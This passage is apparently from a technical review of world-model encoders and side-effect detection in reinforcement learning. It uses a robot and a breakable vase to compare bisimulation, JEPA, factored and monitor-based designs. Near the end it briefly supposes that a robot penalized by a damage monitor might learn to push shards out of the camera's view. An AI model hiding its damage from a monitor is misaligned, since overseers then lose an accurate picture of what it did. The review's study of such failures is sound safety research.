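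Their remedy, ACDF, adds a model that predicts the next code from the present code and action. That prediction fails if the two stops share a code, so training gives them different codes. They prove that the combined loss recovers the controllable state, again assuming that the agent can return from anywhere.

Periodicity alone wouldn't make a multi-step model ignore whether the vase is broken. If the robot can reach the room with the vase intact and the room with it broken from the same starting point and at the same stage of its cycle, the training objective still provides an incentive to separate them.

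### Action-bisimulation

A large $K$ also makes the robot's first action nearly impossible to guess, because after many random steps it could have reached the same place by many routes. In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the one-step model and use the recursion from bisimulation to extend its reach beyond one step.

They start with a one-step encoder $\psi$ whose codes identify the action as well as the full states would, so that $p(a|\psi(s),\psi(s')) = p(a|s,s')$. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ may share a group if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

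$$\psi(s_i) = \psi(s_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(G\,|\,s_i,a) = P(G\,|\,s_j,a).$$

This is the ordinary definition of bisimulation with the one-step code in place of the reward. The corresponding distance is

$$d(s_i,s_j) = (1-c)\,\lVert\psi(s_i)-\psi(s_j)\rVert_1 + c\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),P(\cdot|s_j,a);d\big)\Big],$$

with the average taken over all actions equally. It doesn't depend on a policy, so it avoids the problem that DBC has with routes the robot never takes. Training goes as follows:

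1. The agent acts at random and records what happens, without reward.
2. The one-step encoder $\psi$ learns to identify actions, with a penalty on the size of its codes that pushes it to keep as little as possible.
3. A second encoder $\phi$ learns codes whose distances match the formula. A model of the next code, trained alongside it, supplies the second term.
4. The agent starts learning its task from $\phi$, and the task reward may go on changing the encoder.

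Rudolph and colleagues tested this on a small grid with obstacles, a maze for a rolling ball, and Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. Agents that started from $\phi$ learned faster than those that started from other encoders, and the gap widened when video clips played behind the maze. But by the end of training, the one-step encoder did about as well, with scores of −29.7 against −30.8 in the plain maze and 0.772 against 0.775 in Habitat. A multi-step inverse model, which had to learn from the same random data, scored −127.9 in the maze.

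They also placed single obstacles around the agent on the grid and measured how much the code changed. The one-step code responded only to obstacles right beside the agent. These help to identify the action, because an agent that stays put next to a wall has probably just tried to walk into it. The code from $\phi$ also responded to obstacles several steps away. When the agent was in a corridor it couldn't leave, obstacles outside the corridor made almost no difference.

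### The vase and the evidence of an action

In the six-state room, walking straight takes the robot to the far side and the detour takes it to the corner. The robot's action can be inferred from its new position, so a minimal one-step encoder leaves out the vase. The action-bisimulation distance between the room with the vase intact and the room with it broken therefore starts at zero, and it stays at zero in each round of the calculation because the next states also differ only in the vase.

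Breakage affects the code if it later affects how the robot can move. Suppose shards block one of four directions, and $\psi$ differs by 1 between the blocked and the clear case. With $c = 0.9$, the two rooms are at least 0.1 apart when the robot stands beside the shards. One step from that position, only one action in four leads there, so this route contributes $0.9 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.1 = 0.0225$ to the distance. Two steps from it, the contribution is 0.005. Under the all-action metric, which takes the maximum over actions instead of the average, the contribution from two steps away would be 0.081.

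Now suppose the robot is an arm bolted to a bench, which can either push the vase or wait. The arm returns to its resting place before the camera takes the next picture, so only the vase shows what the arm did. If the encoder omits the vase, the model can't tell the two actions apart, and its loss is 0.693 nats per step. If the encoder includes it, the model can identify the action with certainty as long as the vase was intact beforehand. The training objective therefore gives the encoder a strong incentive to represent the vase in this case.

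The protection disappears if something else also reveals the push. If the same push topples a vase and a lamp, the encoder needs to represent only one of them, and nothing in its training favors the more valuable one. A motor reading from the arm would make it unnecessary to represent either. Rudolph and colleagues describe the same weakness using a screen that displays the last action in one corner. The inverse model is likely to predict the action from the display alone, so the representation can leave out the rest of the picture, including the agent.

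A two-step inverse model does better in the six-state room. The robot can reach the far side in two steps either by walking straight across and then waiting, or by going by way of the corner. Only the straight path breaks the vase. If the two paths are equally common and the vase starts out intact, both first actions are equally likely given the robot's final position, but the state of the vase shows which one it took. The encoder therefore gains 0.693 nats on each such pair by recording the vase.

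Such pairs may be rare, though. AC-State can learn from one uninterrupted run, and if the vase breaks at step 50 of 100,000, every later pair starts with a broken vase. The average gain is then at most about 0.0003 nats per pair, which a bottleneck could easily outweigh. Resetting the room between episodes would solve this in a simulator. But a trail of footprints showing the robot's route would make the vase redundant again.

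### Affecting control and being affected

An object can matter to an agent's control because it limits what the agent can do or because the agent can change it. The earlier classification by reward does not distinguish these two cases.

| | Affects how the robot can move | Doesn't affect how it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can change it | a chair that it may push into the doorway | a vase in the corner |
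| Robot can't change it | a gate that other people open and close | a cloud |

The robot has to represent the chair and the gate to plan a route, while a side-effect penalty has to register the chair and the vase. Lamb and colleagues' definition covers all three, but their guarantee does not cover permanent damage. Action-bisimulation is designed to capture the chair and the gate, but it captures the vase only if the vase is evidence of an action. Rudolph and colleagues prove that their ideal code omits the cloud, meaning anything that neither affects the agent's control nor responds to it, but they say nothing guarantees that the code will keep everything else.

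(An encoder of this kind may also miss a goal that the agent can't move, which VIBES kept because the goal determined the reward. Rudolph and colleagues deal with this by letting the task reward adjust the encoder.)

Recent measurements suggest that the loss is partial. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains an encoder so that the action can be predicted from successive codes, and the next code from the current code and action. In one test, a triangle moved and turned at random. A decoder could redraw the triangle sharply from the code when the recorded actions included both its movement and its rotation, but drew a round blur in the right place when they included only its movement.

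The block-pushing task Push-T is closer to the vase, since the pusher's movement reveals the action. A linear formula recovered 99% of the variation in the pusher's position from the code, but 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for an encoder that used a different safeguard against collapse. A small neural network recovered 88% of the variation in orientation from the first encoder's code and 99% from the second's, so much of the information was still there in a less accessible form. In a task where a gripper moves a cube, the code held the cube's position almost perfectly, which shows that an encoder that is free to drop an object doesn't always do so.

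Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that is irrelevant to the training actions but needed for a later task. They call this "a feature rather than a bug". That is probably true for a robot that has to ignore a television, but it is a drawback for detecting damage.

### Bisimulation without reward

Another way to avoid dependence on the task is to keep bisimulation and delete its reward term. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, do this for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the code of the next observation instead of the observation itself. They start from DINO-WM, which uses image features from a large pretrained vision network and copes badly with new backgrounds. A small added encoder compresses each of the 196 patches of the image from 384 numbers to 32. Its loss combines the error in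 predicting the next code with

$$\Big(\lVert w - w'\rVert_2 - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a')\rVert_2\Big)^2,$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the codes of two stored observations and $T$ predicts what follows each. This is DBC's loss without the reward difference. Toso and colleagues argue that states which evolve alike under the same actions are equivalent enough for planning, and that leaving out reward lets one model serve tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

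But the distance that this defines is zero everywhere. Without reward, the metric is

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \gamma\,W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i),P(\cdot|s_j);d\big).$$

Let $M$ be the largest distance between any two states. The transport distance between two distributions over states is at most $M$, so every distance between states is at most $\gamma M$. This includes $M$ itself, so $M \le \gamma M$, which is possible for $\gamma$ below 1 only when $M = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, distances that start at 1 or less fall below 0.35 within ten rounds and keep shrinking. The size limit that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong derived for DBC is also zero here, because it is proportional to the range of rewards. This is the same embedding collapse that can occur in DBC when reward is rare, except that here no later reward can end it. The exact metric merges the intact vase with the broken one, and one end of the room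 with the other.

The other parts of the loss must therefore determine what the trained encoder keeps. Predicting the next code doesn't prevent collapse, because a code that never changes is perfectly predictable. Yu, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025), using images of zero to eight objects and actions that added or removed one. An encoder trained only to predict its next code gave every image the same code. When it also had to predict a reward for one particular number of objects, its codes formed nine clusters, one for each count, and discarded colour, shape and position. When it had to predict 256 arbitrary weighted sums of the pixels instead of the reward, its codes kept position and some of the colour and shape.

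Yu and colleagues also prove a general version for deterministic environments. If both predictions are perfect, two observations must have different codes whenever the extra target differs between them, either now or after some sequence of actions. So the encoder must distinguish the two states of the vase if the extra target depends on them. Otherwise, under the theorem, it can give both states the same code but doesn't have to.

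JEPA-Bisim has no such target. It prevents collapse by requiring the codes in each training batch to vary by a minimum amount in almost every direction. The requirement concerns only how much the codes vary, so the encoder could meet it by encoding the robot's position, the vase or the wallpaper.

### Slow features and permanent damage

Toso and colleagues want to remove what they call slow features, such as backgrounds, lighting and persistent distractors. These change little from one moment to the next, so a JEPA can predict them easily and tends to fill its code with them. A broken vase is also constant except at the step when it breaks, so it otherwise affects the loss in the same way as a pattern that was always on the floor. Two rooms that differ only in the vase evolve alike, as do two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, and the bisimulation term pulls both pairs together at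 the same rate.

The step when the vase breaks is an exception, because the model then has to predict a change. Keeping the vase in the representation adds no error if the robot's action makes the breakage predictable, but if the pieces scatter unpredictably, leaving the vase out makes prediction easier.

The safeguard against collapse may treat small and large damage differently. The researchers found that the direction in which the image features vary most contains mainly background and layout, and they exempt it from the minimum. A broken vase covers a few patches and would hardly affect that direction, so the minimum might happen to preserve it. Damage that alters most of the picture, such as a flooded floor or a failed light, could fall largely within the exempt direction. If so, the encoder could more easily discard the larger damage, though nobody has tested this.

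In the published tests, the researchers changed the background or added moving dots that never touched the agent. They ran 50 trials per condition. All models trained on 2,000 random trajectories in PointMaze and on only 1,000 samples in PushT.

| | Success, original background | Average relative loss over five visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
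| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% (a slight gain) |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| PushT, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

JEPA-Bisim clearly performs better with new backgrounds, although it does worse on PushT's original one. With 50 trials, differences of a few points mean little. The results also depend on the pretrained features. With a vision network trained from scratch, the average loss in PointMaze was 29.4%. The block in PushT is part of the goal, and neither task contains an object that the agent could disturb without affecting its success.

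### Comparing two actions from the same state

The methods so far learn from logs in which the agent takes one action in each state. If a robot always turns left at a doorway, its log fits any theory of what turning right would do, and a longer log of the same behaviour doesn't help. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, fill this gap by restoring a simulator to a logged state and running a second action from it. Near a given state $s$, they approximate the outcome of action $a$ as $u(s) + Ba$ plus noise. Subtracting the outcomes of two actions leaves

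$$B(a - a') + \text{noise},$$

so everything the outcomes share cancels out. Their model, Fork-JEPA, learns to match the predicted difference between the two next codes to the measured one. It also learns to recover the previous code from the next code and the action, which discourages the encoder from merging different pasts.

If the second action is to do nothing, this is the comparison that the stepwise inaction baseline requires. But Fork-JEPA measures the difference between codes. If the encoder gives the intact and the broken vase the same code, the difference that the model learns to predict leaves out the breakage.

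Wu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the physical difference between two outcomes from the difference between their codes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average. LeWM is the model they started from.

| | Position of the controlled body | Effect of the action, from real outcomes | Effect of the action, from predictions | Planning success |
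|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, LeWM | 0.992 | 0.47 | −0.10 | 86% |
| Two rooms, Fork-JEPA | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 100% |
| PushT, LeWM | 0.956 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 92% |
| PushT, Fork-JEPA | 0.993 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 94% |
| Cube, LeWM | 0.979 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Cube, Fork-JEPA | 0.996 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 80% |

The paired runs added only about 0.5% to a data set of two million steps, and they helped on every task. In the cube task, however, both codes located the gripper almost perfectly but gave almost no information about what the choice of action had changed, even when the formula used the real outcomes. The score is a demanding test because it covers velocities and orientations as well as positions. Still, a code can evidently record the part of the world an agent moves directly while recording the agent's effects poorly.

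Other results suggest that such a model might detect some kinds of damage better than others. In the two-room task, Fork-JEPA's prediction error rose far more when an object jumped to a new place than when it changed colour, whereas LeWM reacted about equally to both. A vase knocked across the room resembles the jump, but a crack or a stain is closer to the colour change. In PushT, training the model to recover the previous code, without the paired actions, reduced the score for reading the block's orientation from 0.81 to 0.49.

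The method also requires restoring a state, and outside a simulator nobody can restore a broken vase to try the other action. People could set up a similar scene with a new vase, but it wouldn't match exactly. The researchers imitated such mismatches in a simple two-dimensional world by shifting the restored starting state by up to 8.7 times the median effect of an action. Planning success stayed within 7% of its original level, but the worst error in the predicted effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66. A side-effect penalty would depend on those predicted effects, so a poor match would probably harm it much more than it harmed planning.

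## Which designs could ignore distractors and still record consequences?

No encoder described so far reliably ignores clouds while recording a broken vase. A designer who wants both could sort information into separate parts instead of deleting it, train on more rewards, preserve as much of the image as possible, or use a second system to detect damage.

### World models that sort information

*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (TIA; Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) trains two world models together. The task model is trained to predict the reward, and the distractor model is trained to hold no information about it. To remove that information, a small network learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's code, while training changes the code until the network does no better than guessing the average. Each model generates an image, and a learned mask blends the two to reconstruct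 the camera image. The policy uses only the task model, so TIA keeps the background but withholds it from the policy.

A vase that never affects reward would go into the distractor model along with the clouds. Both models receive the robot's actions, so TIA doesn't separate what the robot caused from what would have happened anyway. Fu and colleagues also assume that, given the action, the two codes evolve independently, which suits a car and the leaves beside the road better than a robot and the vase it hits. To predict the breakage, the distractor model needs the robot's position. But the position also predicts reward, so training tends to remove it from the distractor model, which may then predict the breakage no better than it predicts a passing cloud. The block-moving tests don't show whether this happens, because Fu and colleagues turned off collisions between objects.

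*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead separates parts of a scene by whether the robot can control them. One branch of the model receives the robot's actions and is trained so that an inverse dynamics model can infer those actions from it. Another branch predicts the future without the actions, and a third encodes the static background from the first few frames. With video backgrounds, Iso-Dream scored 911 on a walking task and 659 on a running task, compared with 655 and 475 for DreamerV2, a world model without separate branches.

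An intact vase would start out in the static branch. That branch uses only early frames, so it can't show the vase breaking, and one of the other two branches has to represent the shards. The branch with actions should do this, but shards lying still are easy to predict without knowing the robot's actions, so the action-free branch could represent them instead.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to objects that respond to the agent only occasionally. In table hockey, the extended model assigns the puck to the noncontrollable branch, since its path rarely depends on the robot, but lets the robot's state influence that branch for the moments when the robot hits the puck. Similarly, a vase can stand still for a thousand steps and respond to the robot in only one. A detector that read only the controllable branch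 would miss that response.

The original version could also fail in the opposite way, which the paper calls training collapse. The controllable branch, which receives the actions, captured nearly all the motion in the scene, including the background's, and this would cause false alarms. The remedy is to feed the model several hypothetical actions from the same state, encourage the controllable branch to predict different outcomes for them, and penalize differences in the other branch's predictions.

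### Four separate blocks

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents IFactor, a method that keeps all four combinations of controllability and reward relevance from the grid in *Denoised MDPs*. In the paper's example of driving a car, the music and the position of ornaments are controllable but irrelevant to reward. Extra terms in the training loss make the controllable blocks informative about the last action and the reward-relevant blocks informative about future reward, and discourage the other blocks from holding the same information.

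Liu and colleagues prove that each learned block corresponds one-to-one with the true one, provided that the observation and the future reward together determine all the hidden variables. The proof therefore doesn't cover a vase hidden behind a sofa. It also assumes that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when observations are too infrequent to separate events, as might happen if the robot hit the vase and the vase shattered between two camera frames.

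One IFactor experiment comes close to a vase test. It added two distractors to the pole-balancing task: a second cart and pole that the agent couldn't control, and a green light that it could control but that had no effect on reward. IFactor put the light in the controllable, reward-irrelevant block and the second cart in the uncontrollable one. A side-effect detector needs this separation, although the agent could presumably change the light many times, unlike a vase, which can break only once.

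The same experiment shows a limitation of IFactor, which classed the angle of the agent's own pole as uncontrollable because a push moves the cart immediately and the pole one step later. By this standard, if the robot bumps a table and the vase on it falls a step later, the vase would be classed as uncontrollable, like the clouds.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds four such groups to a pretrained video world model with 350 million parameters. It freezes the image encoder and trains the groups to jointly reproduce the encoder's output, so information about the vase should survive somewhere in the groups if that output contained it. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. On ten familiar tasks, the average planning score rose from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an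 expert scores 1. In four new environments, neither the original nor the modified model did meaningfully better than random.

Jha and colleagues also rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the code fell into the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original code. They don't report how much of it went to the controllable group, where it would look like something the robot had done. They also say they haven't evaluated whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. They may not, because every group is computed from the whole image and the training loss doesn't reward a controllable group for recording what the action changed. The damage pairs proposed earlier, which differ only in whether a bottle is standing, would help test whether they do.

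### Reading the vase's block

Let $u$ be the block for what is controllable but irrelevant to reward. A detector could penalize the robot by

$$\beta\,\lVert u_{t+1} - \hat u_{t+1}(\varnothing)\rVert,$$

where $u_{t+1}$ is the block's code after the robot acts and $\hat u_{t+1}(\varnothing)$ is the model's prediction of that code had the robot done nothing. This is the stepwise inaction baseline, and it doesn't require anyone to restore a broken vase. If the sorting works, a passing cloud changes neither term. The training data must include enough idling for the model to predict its results, as CausalDreamer's data do.

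No published study appears to have tried this. The four methods use their separate parts to train policies or to plan. *DWM* (2026), which separates the world's effects from those of actions in a latent world model, also uses that model to plan.

A detector of this kind could penalize a robot for completing its task. In the RoboDesk task, where the robot presses a button to turn a television picture green, IFactor put the greenness of the picture in the controllable, reward-irrelevant block. Once the model has encoded the button press, the greenness adds nothing to its prediction of reward. The proposed penalty would therefore count the intended result as a side effect. The block would also contain footprints on the carpet, and the distance between codes does not reflect how much more a broken vase matters. Shards that slow the robot down would be in the controllable, reward-relevant block,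 so the penalty would miss them. Penalizing changes in both blocks would catch them, but would also penalize much of the robot's ordinary movement.

Adding the penalty to the reward creates another problem, because the vase then affects reward. If the sorting continues to train on the new reward, information about the vase should move out of the block that the detector reads. A designer could avoid this by training the detector's model on the original task reward and then freezing it. The policy would still need information about the vase to walk around it. Supplying that information may reduce task performance, since in Liu and colleagues' tests a policy given all four blocks did worse than one given only the two reward-relevant blocks.

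### Training on future tasks

The vase would become reward-relevant if the robot also had tasks that involved it. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues generate such tasks automatically. Each state of the environment can be the goal of a later task, and the agent receives an extra reward for being able to reach these goals:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

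$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that.

In the six-state room with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that has reached the far side without breaking the vase can reach all six goals, and the average of $\gamma^{N_i}$ is 0.87. If it has broken the vase, it can't reach the three goals with an intact vase, and the average is 0.47. The difference rewards the robot for taking the detour.

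This reward alone would encourage the robot to take the sushi off the conveyor belt, because some future tasks need uneaten sushi. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, while the first agent performs the current task. Both agents then try to reach the future goal, and the first earns credit only when both have reached it. In a deterministic environment, the value of a goal becomes $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$, where $s'$ is the second agent's state. The second agent can't reach a goal that needs uneaten sushi, so the first earns nothing by saving it. In the room, the averages become 0.825 with the vase intact and 0.42 with it broken, so the incentive to spare the vase is unchanged.

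The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. In the box tasks, the agent can push boxes into positions from which it can't recover them. The "learned" version estimates the values of goals with a neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
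| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The learned version compresses the current state and the goal into five numbers each. At each update, it trains on ten goals from a store of 100 states the agent has visited. These codes evidently retained enough about the vase for the agent to avoid it in most episodes. However, the agents worked in small gridworlds, and nobody seems to have used future tasks to train an image encoder that also has to ignore moving backgrounds.

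Such an encoder, like a single-task encoder, would merge any states that none of its training tasks distinguishes. If one possible task in 20 needs an intact vase, a random selection of ten tasks will include no such task about 60% of the time, and a selection of 100 will include none about 0.6% of the time. Even if one of 100 training tasks needs the vase, training the encoder on the average reward divides that task's reward difference by 100, and an information bottleneck might discard what remains.

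Using every state as a goal avoids this selection problem but makes the clouds relevant again. If one goal is to stand on the near side in sunshine, a robot under a cloud has to wait, so the weather affects the value of that goal and becomes useful for the encoder to record. Designers could define goals only over what the robot can change, but they would need an encoder that already makes this distinction.

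### Reconstruction and general-purpose features

Reconstruction gives an encoder some reason to record the shards even if they don't affect reward, but the incentive is weak for small objects.

Suppose the vase covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, and leaving it out of the code makes each of those pixels wrong by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This raises the average squared error by about 0.00035. Leaving out a cloud that changes the brightness of half the image by 0.05 raises the error by 0.00125, over three times as much. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) makes the same general point that, with equal weight on every pixel, a model can leave out a small but important part of the state with almost no increase in error.

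*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in the video game Hollow Knight. A trained world model called STORM redrew the background accurately but missed the player's character and the boss it was fighting. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically by shrinking important objects in five control tasks, for example reducing a ball to a twelfth of its usual size and the target in a reaching task to a third. Their method replaces reconstruction with an objective that matches the world model's state to the encoder's output while discouraging duplicate information. It did substantially better than DreamerV3, which reconstructs images.

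The agents in these studies needed the neglected objects to earn reward, so both reward and pixel error favoured encoding them. Only pixel error favours encoding a small vase that doesn't affect reward, so an encoder is probably more likely to omit the vase than the ball or the boss.

Predictions can also lose objects that were in the encoder's input. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a world model of a robot arm predicting 64 steps of a demonstration. In one variant, the object in the gripper vanishes partway through and reappears only in the basket. If a detector used such a model to predict the idle outcome, a vase that vanished from the prediction would look like one the robot had changed.

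Keeping everything also uses capacity. When Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer on a running task with a plain background, halving or doubling the model's size made little difference. With a complex background, performance was much worse and improved with size, which suggests that the background was taking up capacity the task needed. *ALPS* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off for an image encoder trained on several objectives at once. Dropping reconstruction reduced the error in reading the physical state from the code by 8.5%, but made the redrawn images far less accurate. The best code for redrawing a scene may therefore not be the best for locating the objects in it. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) responds to such problems with HRSSM, which drops pixel reconstruction and so removes the only incentive to record an irrelevant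 vase.

Another way to keep more information is to use features from a network pretrained on many kinds of images. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues added such features to STORM, using a frozen network that tracks objects through a video. People marked the important objects, typically in 6 to 12 frames. On 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 114% to 135% of a human's. Nearly all the gain came from games in which the tracker could find every important object.

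This method could follow even a small vase, but only if someone had listed it among the objects to track. The choice of features also matters. SAM2 tracks objects better than Cutie on standard tests, but agents did better with Cutie's features, perhaps because SAM2's features lose information about position. Similarly, a feature that identifies a vase well might contain little information about whether it is cracked.

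Even a complete record of the scene doesn't show what caused each change, so a penalty based on that record would still need an accurate inaction baseline to cancel out background changes.

### A separate monitor

The policy's encoder could keep ignoring everything except the task if a separate system detected damage. A monitor could take short clips from before and after an action, encode both with its own network, and estimate the probability $p$ that something harmful has happened. The program would subtract $\beta p$ from the robot's reward. Training the monitor on people's judgements would push its encoder to represent an intact vase differently from a broken one, even when the difference doesn't affect the task.

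Its designers have to collect those judgements for many kinds of damage, and also for harmless changes such as an opened curtain or a moved chair. Reports of harm are easier to collect than labels for every clip, but they arrive late, and a clip without a report may show damage that nobody noticed. Krakovna and colleagues doubt how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects. They expect the result to depend on the variety of situations that people have judged, and consider an automatic penalty more reliable. They also suggest combining the penalty with human oversight, so that people have less to teach.

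The SafeLIBERO safety layer and the side-effect signal in SafeLife show that information from outside the policy can reduce damage. But in both cases, the designers had already specified what counted as an obstacle or damage. A monitor that must learn this from examples may miss kinds of damage that the examples don't include.

Labels of harm also don't identify the cause, since a dog can break a vase too. In a simulator, an inaction baseline can show whether the robot was responsible. In a real room, the designers can make the robot pause at random times and compare how often damage occurs in idle and active periods. If vases break in 2% of idle periods and 5% of active ones, the robot is responsible for about three breakages per 100 active periods. Distinguishing this from chance would take roughly 300 periods of each kind, during which about 21 vases would break. The comparison gives only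 an average, so attributing a particular breakage to the robot would require other evidence, such as contact sensor data or a video of its arm touching the vase.

When damage is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If the robot breaks something once in 1,000 crossings, and the monitor catches 95% of breakages but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless crossings, about one alarm in 12 is real. A robot penalized for alarms during training might also learn to push the shards out of the camera's view.

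### Cost, false alarms and missed effects

| Design | Main cost | Likely false alarms | Likely missed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored world model | extra models and careful tuning | footprints, intended results, background in the wrong part | rare or delayed damage that the model treats as uncontrollable |
| Future tasks | learning values for many goals | weather, if goals include it | anything no chosen task needs |
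| Reconstruction or pretrained features | capacity and computation | scenery, unless the baseline cancels it | small objects and fine cracks |
| Separate monitor | human labels and a second system | harmless changes that look like damage, damage by others | kinds of damage absent from the labels |

These methods need a moderate amount of computing by current standards. CausalDreamer's two training stages took 212 GPU-hours on top of the pretrained model. On one walking task, Morihira and colleagues' method took 4.4 hours to train, while training with reconstruction took 7.0. Human labels could easily cost more than the computing in either case, especially if each new home or workplace needs its own.

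For a robot in an ordinary room, the monitor seems the safest choice for damage that people can anticipate, because it is the only design trained directly to distinguish a broken vase from a footprint. A factored model is more promising for damage that nobody has thought to label, if it can sort rare events correctly. The two could work together, with the factored model picking out changes that the robot may have caused and people labelling only those. Reading both controllable blocks would be less of a problem at that stage than in a penalty, because a false alarm would take up a few seconds of a person's time instead of discouraging the robot from moving.
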